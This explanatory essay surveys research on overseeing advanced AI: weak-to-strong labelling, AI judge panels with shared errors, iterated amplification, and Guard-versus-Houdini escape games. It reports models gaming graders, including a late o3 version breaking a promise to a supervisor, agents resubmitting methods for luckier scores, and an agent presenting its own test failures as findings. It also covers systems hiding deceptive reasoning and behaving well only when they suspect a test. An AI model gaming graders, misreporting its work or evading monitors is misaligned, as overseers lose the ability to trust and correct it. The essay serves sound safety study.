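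An older method, which looked inside the model for a pattern that satisfied logical consistency, had this difficulty. It could separate the claims into two groups but could not determine which group was true. Wen and colleagues tested it by treating each group in turn as the true one and reporting the better result, but it still reached only 67, 63 and 53 per cent on the first three tasks in the results table. They cite a finding by Farquhar and colleagues that many prominent features of a text other than its truth can satisfy the consistency rules.

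The new method chooses between the mirror images by using what the model learned from its original training text. People write that honesty is harmless far more often than they write that lying is, so the model gives the first row higher probabilities. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) formalizes this argument. It treats the pretrained model as a prior, meaning a set of expectations formed before the new task, and coherence as a measure of how well the labels fit those expectations. It therefore describes the process as semi-supervised, although nobody labels anything for the new task. The training text serves as outside information, like the 360 degrees of a circle, but it is far less exact.

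The prior can supply only distinctions that the model already makes. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The model had no information about this taste, and its labels were no better than chance.

A harder case is a model that labels claims by what a knowledgeable person would say instead of by what is true. Its labels would be consistent and easy to predict from one another, and they would match any answer key written by knowledgeable people. The 90.9 per cent on common misconceptions is good evidence that the model was not just repeating popular belief, but it is not evidence that the model was following truth rather than expert opinion where the two agree. The two would differ only on questions that experts get wrong, which are the questions where people most need a better overseer.

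Repeating the process does not supply the missing evidence. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025) report in *Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now* that continued training on a model's own output worsened its performance, and they warn that mistakes accumulate from round to round.

### Learning what the grader rewards

Much of a modern model's training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be another AI model or a program that runs tests. A model can get high scores by doing what its developers intended, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. These two approaches look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

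Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test whether a model follows its grader's preferences or those of the company's leaders. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on separate sets of thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one set, the grader favoured double quotation marks in computer code and the company's leaders favoured single ones. In the other, these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and counted the single and double quotation marks in their code.

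This too is a reversal. The model's tendency to use double quotation marks is the same in both copies, so subtracting one result from the other removes it and leaves twice the amount by which the grader's preference affects the model more than the leaders' preference does. The researchers measure the effects in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't, because percentages have little room to move near 0 or 100.

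An earlier version of the test failed because it named only one authority. Models assumed that the others shared that authority's preference, so the results did not show whom a model was trying to please. The researchers checked the new version on three models, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one the company's leaders. It identified the right authority in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four main sets of tasks.

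Højmark and colleagues then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of its training, all without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew from the earliest stage to the latest, while the balance between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets, and results were mixed on the other two.

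They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, and the gap, in log-odds, between the two beliefs.

| Stage of training | Told the grader rewards finishing the task | Told the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
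| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any documents, so the change in its behaviour came from the belief that the grader wanted honesty. An evaluator who saw only the 9 per cent rate might conclude that the model was honest.

Other models may not behave this way. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the same rise. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it does not overturn the o3 result.

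In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues ask why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Their mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures behind such changes so that researchers can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. One such argument is that more diverse training makes a model more likely to end up seeking reward, and *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to support this hypothesis.

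Training on varied tasks could favor a habit of pleasing the grader over tricks that each work on only one task. Suppose each successful training step multiplies the odds of the strategy behind it by 1.01. After 1,000 steps on a single task, the odds of both the habit and that task's trick would rise by a factor of about 21,000. If the same 1,000 steps were spread evenly over 100 tasks, each trick would get only ten steps, and its odds would rise by a factor of about 1.1. The habit works on every task, so its odds would still rise by a factor of about 21,000, and it could overtake the tricks even if it started out a thousand times rarer.

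Training lacks the last of the seven features that let less accurate tools certify more accurate ones, which is that the object must not respond to the test. Unlike a plate, a model in training changes after every score and can learn what the grader looks for, because the scores carry information about the grader as well as the task. Weak labels similarly contain the supervisor's mistakes as well as its knowledge.

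Telling the model directly what the grader prefers would not be a reliable test either. In some of Højmark and colleagues' examples, models recognised such a statement as a trap and gave the answer they expected an evaluator to approve. The researchers used invented documents to avoid this, but on some tasks the models seldom recalled what they had read. A small gap on those tasks could mean that the grader's preferences have little influence on the model, or only that the documents had little effect.

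## Panels of AI judges and the errors they share

A model in training can learn its grader's mistakes along with the task. Developers try to reduce those mistakes by using several AI models as judges and combining their verdicts, much as Maudslay averaged the errors of two lead screws. The judges may vote on whether an answer is right, score it, or review a longer piece of work. Combining their verdicts helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes.

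### What a majority vote can do

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a group decides better than its members. Suppose five judges answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

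If judges are each right 70 per cent of the time and err independently, the accuracy of their majority vote approaches 100 per cent as more judges are added. If they always err together, it stays at 70 per cent. Voting lowers accuracy when each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, and a majority of five such independent judges is right 32 per cent of the time.

Judges can also share some mistakes and not others. Suppose a quarter of the questions are traps, and each judge has a 10 per cent chance of getting a trap right and a 90 per cent chance of getting any other question right. Each judge's average accuracy is still 70 per cent, but adding more judges soon stops helping.

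| Number of judges | Independent mistakes | Some trap questions | Always err together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 75% | 70% |
| 9 | 90% | 75% | 70% |
| 25 | 98% | 75% | 70% |

The trap questions also make agreement misleading. When five independent judges are unanimous, they are wrong about one time in 70, but with the trap questions this rises to one time in four.

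### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 349 models that had answered 12,032 questions for a Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs agreed 42 per cent of the time, while random choices among the wrong answers would give 13 per cent. For 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the figures were 60 and 33 per cent. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

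Some wrong answers are easier than others to mistake for the right one, so models could agree this often without having learned from the same data. But errors shared for this reason harm a panel as much as errors caused by shared training.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA, which allows for the fact that accurate models agree often because both are right. Two independent models that are each right on 80 per cent of four-option questions would agree on about 65 per cent of them. If they actually agree on 85 per cent, CAPA is

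(0.85 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57.

A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is in each option.

More accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this on two sets of hard questions, after sorting 130 models into five bands by accuracy and comparing each model with others in its band from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same after controlling for company, architecture and size. This is a problem for oversight because people most need help checking the strongest models.

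Errors in the answer keys may explain part of the trend. If a key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and both be marked wrong, which looks like a shared mistake. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their recorded mistakes.

### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this overlap weakens a panel. Nine models from seven companies read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

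The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the formula for correlated averages, nine such judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges, and adding more could not raise that figure above 2.6.

Kohli then simulated judges with the same error rates but independent mistakes. The table compares the simulation with the real panel on four sets of 1,000 questions.

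| Task | Real panel | Best single judge | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel did not clearly beat its best member on any task, though a developer would need the correct answers to know which member was best. Verga and colleagues had earlier found that panels of small models outperformed single large judges, but Kohli explains that they compared the panel with an average judge instead of the best one.

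The simulation accounted for differences in difficulty between questions, measured by how much people disagreed about them. On the MNLI pairs, these differences explained only 7 per cent of the gap, or 14 per cent with a finer division, so the questions that mislead models are mostly not the ones people disagree about. For example, the judges labelled too many pairs as contradictions, which accounted for about half of the wrong labels on questions that all nine got wrong.

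The judges included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Newer judges would probably be more accurate, but there is little reason to expect them to be more independent, because more capable models tend to be more alike.

### Judges that favour similar work

A judge without an answer key has to grade against its own answers, so it gives credit for mistakes it would make itself. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the judge would answer 80 correctly. They are both right on 55 questions and both wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer to 9 of those 15, the judge scores the model at 55 + 9 = 64.

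A model better than the judge loses marks instead. Suppose it answers 90 questions correctly, the judge gets 76 of those right too, and both give the same wrong answer to 4 others. The judge accepts the 4 shared errors but rejects the 14 answers that only the model got right, so the model scores 80. Kim and colleagues found both effects on HELM. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated stronger ones. Overseers of advanced AI would face the problem of underrating stronger models, since they most need to recognise answers they could not have produced.

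Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models to hard questions. A judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a larger Llama model as 67 per cent correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model actually scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. Across all the judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores, and a weaker link remained after allowing for the models' accuracy. The experiment does not prove that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its ability.

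Self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output, is hard to measure because a model that always prefers its own answers to a much weaker model's may be right to do so. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early studies for mixing bias with real differences in quality. To avoid this problem, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) used pairs of answers of equal quality. Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other model's and three showed no clear bias.

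*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how AI judges ranked their own answers to medical questions with how outside judges ranked the same answers. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did, and favoured answers from its own model family by about as much. Revealing which model wrote each answer changed the bias by only about 8 per cent, so hiding the names does little to reduce it.

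By contrast, in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that self-preference disappeared when judges were not told whose work they were scoring, on a task designed to separate self-preference from writing style and quality. Work labelled as the judge's own scored higher, even if the label was false. Both results fit the suggestion in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) that a model may rate a certain style highly and write in that style itself. It would then favour its own prose without recognising it, and lose that preference when style no longer matters.

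Such a bias does the most harm when the work under review is not good enough. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work and that none met the standard it expects of employees. If a model that favours its own style both wrote and reviewed Epoch's reports, it could approve work that Epoch's staff would reject.

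### Making the errors differ

Choosing judges from different developers reduces shared errors only slightly. On the Hugging Face questions, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and a shared architecture added about 8 points. Models with neither in common still agreed far more often than chance. In Kohli's panel, the two judges with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from rival companies.

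Kohli also tried changing the panel and its instructions on the MNLI pairs.

| Panel | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|
| All nine models | 2.18 |
| The best model from each of the seven companies | 1.93 |
| Nine models with reworded instructions | 2.17 |
| Nine models with the labels in reverse order | 2.15 |
| Nine models with more randomness in their answers | 2.17 |
| Nine models that write out their reasoning first | 1.94 |

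None of these changes helped. Asking the models to reason first made their errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0 to 69.2 per cent.

Judges might share fewer errors if they differed more in training or method. Goel and colleagues found that training a model on a weaker supervisor's labels worked better when the two had made different mistakes before training. They looked at questions that the supervisor got right but that the same models got wrong when trained on correct answers instead. The models trained on the supervisor's labels got 42 per cent of these right, so they had evidently learned something from the supervisor that they did not already know. In proof checking, the independently written checker nanoda caught bugs in Lean's kernel, while a checker that copied part of the kernel's design had one of the same bugs. No comparable test shows how much AI judges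 would gain from seeing different evidence or using different methods.

Human judges seem to be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the first three tasks. But the correct answer on those tasks was whatever most people chose, so a mistake that most people shared would have counted as correct. The estimate probably overstates their independence.

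Even one independent judge could be valuable. If the panel averaged scores from the nine models, adding a judge of similar accuracy whose errors were unrelated to theirs would make the panel equivalent to 3.2 independent judges instead of 2.2. Adding more models like the original nine could never raise it that far. But the new judge's score would need nearly a third of the total weight to produce this gain. If it had only one vote among ten, it would rarely change the result.

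### Finding the errors that judges share

Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the MNLI pairs, and they were right on 290 and wrong on 29. Because the votes look the same in both cases, nobody could identify the 29 errors from the votes alone.

Some statistical methods estimate each judge's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. They therefore miss errors that the judges share, just as the three-cornered hat misses a disturbance common to all three clocks. One such method lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0 to 70.7 per cent. Weighting the judges by their real accuracy, which requires correct answers, raised the panel's accuracy only to 72.2 per cent.

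A developer could instead send every disputed question to people. In Kohli's data, they would then review about 251 of the panel's 280 mistakes, but they would have to answer 681 of the 1,000 questions, and the 29 unanimous mistakes would remain. To find those, someone has to check a random sample of the verdicts on which the judges agree. A sample of 50 will include at least one mistake 99 times out of 100 if 9 per cent of those verdicts are wrong, but will probably include none if only one in a thousand is wrong.

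AI judges can reduce the number of correct answers an evaluation needs, but Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more capable than the model it grades can at best halve that number. An evaluation that needs 1,000 expert answers would still need at least 500 with such a judge. Kim and colleagues recommend using known answers to measure each judge's error separately for each model it grades, because a judge that overrates one model may underrate another.

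For some work, expert opinion is the best available evidence. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked AI safety researchers to compare research proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs where the researchers had a strong preference, and estimated that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed on about 55 of the pairs (60 per cent). Tossing a coin would match 46 on average, with a standard deviation of about 5, so this is weak evidence that the model could judge proposals at all. The researchers could share mistakes too, and only carrying out the proposals would show which were better.

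Sometimes a new experiment can replace a panel's opinion. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot study in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models but set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A panel that read only the report could easily have accepted that conclusion, but rerunning the test with a higher limit would show whether the models could answer.

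## Using each AI system to check its successor

Toolmakers used one generation of lathes to cut the screws for the next, and several plans for overseeing advanced AI follow a similar pattern. People check a system not much more capable than themselves, that system helps them check a slightly stronger one, and so on. Each check only has to cover a small gap in ability, but an error that one generation misses can pass to all later ones.

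### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to train AI on tasks too large for one person to judge, such as comparing two designs for a city's transit system. They called it iterated amplification. It repeats three steps:

1. A person takes a question, splits it into smaller ones, gives these to copies of an AI model and combines the answers.
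2. Developers train the model to give, by itself, the answer that the person and the copies reached together.
3. The improved model becomes the person's new helper.

At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help. Once the model has learned those answers, the person can use it to answer slightly harder questions. In the transit example, some copies of the model might estimate costs while others look for neighbourhoods that a design serves badly. The person decides how much each consideration matters, and the model gradually learns those value judgements too.

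Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five puzzles, with a short program in place of the person. In one puzzle, a table sends each of 64 numbers to another, and the model must find where a number ends up after many moves. To find the result of 32 moves, the program gets the result of 16 from the model, then has the model work out 16 more from there. The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

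The model was always a little less accurate than the combination it imitated. Accuracy fell further on harder questions because each one needed several correct answers to easier ones. If the model answers 16-move questions correctly 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, a 32-move answer, which combines two of those answers, is right about 98 per cent of the time.

The program also made fewer errors because it could look up any single move in the table and always get the correct result. In a puzzle about finding the shortest route, it checked that each proposed next stop was connected to the start. If two stops passed, it queried the model for each stop's distance from the destination and kept the closer one. A person judging a transit system can look up far fewer such facts.

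Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles do not show whether people can divide real problems in this way. Critics of such schemes doubt that they always can. Two researchers with three months each cannot necessarily do what one researcher does in six, because the second has to work from what the first wrote down.

On its own, iterated amplification trains a successor without inspecting it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person also inspects the model, with the model's own help, whenever the training target changes.

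### Small losses over many generations

Suppose each generation of AI keeps 98 per cent of whatever made the previous one trustworthy. After 20 generations, about 67 per cent (0.98²⁰) remains. Nobody can really measure trustworthiness as a percentage, but the example shows why comparing each system only with the one before it is not enough, because the two would look almost the same.

The total error levels off if each generation also removes a fixed share of the error it inherits. Suppose every generation first removes half of the existing error, then adds 2 points. By the formula for repeated correction, the total settles at 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4 points. If each generation removes only a tenth, the total reaches about 18 points after 20 generations and settles at 20. Errors that no generation can detect are never removed, so they keep accumulating.

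### Ratings for overseers and their opponents

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a weaker AI system can oversee a stronger one. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to escape it. Each model received separate ratings for the two roles on the Elo scale used in chess. A Guard with rating E_G beats a Houdini with rating E_H with probability

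1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Two sides with equal ratings each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a side rated 400 points higher than its opponent has a 91 per cent chance. Engels and colleagues measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once the model plays perfectly. Results from a simple counting game fitted this pattern.

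They then ran four games meant to resemble oversight. The table gives the estimated chance of success when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability and the overseers use the best number of steps.

| Game | The Guard's task | Who gains more from greater ability | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden killer through discussion and votes | Guard | 13.5% |
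| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a program with a hidden fault | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | Guard | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses is right half the time, so the result for debate is less impressive than it looks. In Backdoor Code, the stronger Houdinis were no better at hiding the faults in their programs, but they won more often because more of their faulty programs worked as planned.

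Engels and colleagues also calculated whether several small steps are better than one large one. Suppose greater general ability raises both sides' game ratings equally. Let G be the total gap in general ability, and let a be the Guard's lead at the game over an equally capable Houdini. With n equal steps, the Guard is G/n − a points behind at each, so the chance that every step succeeds is

[1/(1 + 10^((G/n − a)/400))]ⁿ.

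The next table applies this to a gap of 1,200 points and a lead of 400.

| Steps | Success at each step | Success at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 24% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 76% | 19.2% |
| 10 | 83% | 16.2% |
| 20 | 88% | 7.1% |

Smaller steps help at first because each Guard faces a weaker opponent. But even against an equally capable opponent, a Guard with a 400-point lead succeeds only 91 per cent of the time, so adding steps eventually does more harm than good. If the Guard has no lead, a single step is best. In the real games, the best number of steps grew with the gap for Mafia, Debate and Wargames. For Backdoor Code, two steps were best over a middle range of gaps, and one step was best for larger gaps.

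The games used models available by early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Engels and colleagues ran games only for single steps and calculated the results for longer chains by assuming that the steps are independent. In their model, one failure ends the chain, and no later system can repair it. Within those limits, the calculation suggests that before adding more steps, developers should look for ways to give the overseer an advantage, perhaps more time or a view of the other system's internal workings.

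### Whether successors can repair errors

Some safety researchers expect AI systems to do the repairs. In one version of the plan, a system that can do three months of a researcher's work builds and tests one that can do six months' work. That system builds one that can do a year's work, and so on, until seven doublings would reach 32 years. With so few generations, a loss of 2 per cent at each doubling would leave 87 per cent.

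Supporters compare an AI system's good behaviour to a ball resting in a bowl, which rolls back after a small push but could go over the rim after a large one. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, its predecessors might have time to find and fix whatever went wrong. They might also create varied successors that tend to fail in different ways, so that some notice the others' faults. Nobody has shown that alignment behaves like the ball, and AI judges often share errors even when they come from different companies.

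The plan also needs a trustworthy first generation. A system that only pretends to share its developers' aims could behave well in every test and then build a successor to serve its own aims. If developers found signs of deceptive reasoning and trained the system until the signs disappeared, they couldn't tell from this alone whether it had stopped reasoning that way or had become better at hiding it.

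One response is to train against one detection method and keep another in reserve, like the finished surface plate that Holtzapffel told makers to put away. The reserve method helps only if it catches what the first one misses. If developers keep adjusting the system until it passes both, they no longer have an independent check.

### Handing over the research

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader plan in which AI agents would do the research itself. They would gather evidence that each new generation is safe and take over more of the work as they improve. People would hand over the main responsibility once the agents were better than humans at every relevant task.

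Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could go badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Much of the research has no clear test of success, so mistakes can go unnoticed. The mistakes would also be correlated, because the agents share weights, training and data, and the human researchers who check them have biases in common. Suppose three studies each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a danger. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand, but if they share a faulty assumption, it could be one time in ten. A safety assessment based on independent errors would then greatly underestimate the risk, even if every study reported its results correctly.

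Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks researchers have a real chance of making such a plan work. He divides research into three kinds by how people can check it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a test score. In what he calls normal science, people can run more experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting, people can do little except think and argue, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

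Carlsmith would start by automating the work that experiments can check. AI systems could then run many studies of oversight methods and of how models behave on unfamiliar tasks, and people could use the results to decide how far to trust AI on conceptual questions. This resembles using a tested instrument to build the next one. People would still have to judge that behaviour on checkable questions carries over to conceptual ones, and a scheming system could behave differently on the conceptual ones.

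He also discusses judging research by examining either the work itself or the system that produced it. A crowd of untrained people would struggle to assess new work in string theory, even with AI help, but they might learn something from how reliable its author had been on easier problems. Carlsmith thinks that if the author might be scheming, people would probably need strong ways to check the work itself.

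Other critics reject the plan without predicting how it would fail. They argue that a company that expects AI to solve alignment is admitting that it cannot solve the problem itself, and is relying on an untried method for a problem of unknown difficulty. They compare the company to a space programme that builds rockets from wood and counts the switch from maple to oak as progress towards a material that will not burn. Some defenders reply that a less careful company might otherwise build the technology first, but this gives no reason to think the method will work.

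The stakes the critics describe also differ from those in engineering. A maker can rescrape a bad plate, and Maudslay and Barton could return to work after Troughton found their screws full of errors. Developers who wrongly certify a system capable of escaping their control might not get a second attempt.

### AI researchers on measurable problems

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested the part of the plan that is easiest to check. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and following harmful instructions. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, saw the score and tried again.

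The share of the gap to a perfect score that the best methods closed ranged from 26 per cent for flattery to 96 per cent for exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. These methods improved results on tests the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, although those researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it somewhat.

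In another experiment, close to the situation the plan requires, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored slightly higher on a general measure of ability (158 against 156). Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the safety gap in about 60 hours, while the released version of Opus 4.8 had closed 72 per cent. However, the early version had already received some alignment training.

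This is good evidence that a slightly weaker system can help improve its successor, but weaker evidence that it can certify one. Sonnet 5 selected its data to raise scores on Petri, an automated tool that uses simulated conversations to look for bad behaviour, and the reported results are also Petri scores. People had chosen the ten problems in advance. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to improve against when a failure is too new or rare to have a test, and that some failures may appear only after days of work.

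The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor caught 39 cases among 1,601 methods in the main study, and in 26 of them an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. People may find it hard to catch such cheating by reading the records. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three projects at Arcadia Impact, reports that each run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes full of jargon, and that researchers who looked through them often got the wrong impression.

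### Choosing between safety proposals

Someone certifying a successor would also have to judge which research to trust or pursue, and no test score settles that. For TASTE, the benchmark on which Claude Fable 5 matched experts' choices 60 per cent of the time, Baig and colleagues used researchers' preferences in place of correct answers. Those preferences were unreliable before any discussion, when another researcher agreed with a given preference only 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance.

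Agreement rose to 68 per cent after researchers talked in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements made with strong confidence. In each final pair of proposals, one also had to score at least two points higher out of five, so the benchmark covers only the clearest cases. Researchers had about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four to discuss it, so longer study might have changed their minds.

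Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated confidence by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs it affected. More thinking helped Fable 5, which scored only 48 per cent at its lowest effort setting.

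Apart from Fable 5, every frontier model that Baig and colleagues tested scored within the range expected from guessing. A model with a low score could still have good judgement, because it could be right where the experts are wrong. But this test cannot show whether it is, so the results give no grounds for letting a model decide whether the evidence for its successor's safety is sound.

### When the system suspects a test

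A successor may also do well on a test because it knows it is being tested. If a model suspects in 96 per cent of cases that its alignment is being tested, its good results may not show how it behaves when it has no such suspicion.

That figure alone would not show that the model behaved better because of its suspicion. But it would leave only about 40 in every 1,000 tests for finding out how the model behaves without suspicion. If the model behaved well in all 40, the true rate of bad behaviour in such cases could still be as high as 7 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If it behaved well in 1,000 such cases, that limit would fall to 0.3 per cent.

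Evaluators would also need to know how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use. If the suspicion is just as common there, the tests may represent real behaviour fairly well. If it is rarer, evaluators could try to change only the model's beliefs about being watched and compare the results, as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about the grader.

Training can make the problem worse if developers keep whichever version scores best, because a version may score well by recognising that it is being tested. When Chen and colleagues had Sonnet 5 work on the early version of Opus 4.8, they rejected any solution that made the model more aware of being tested. That rule can stop this awareness from growing during the work, but it does not remove any the model already had.
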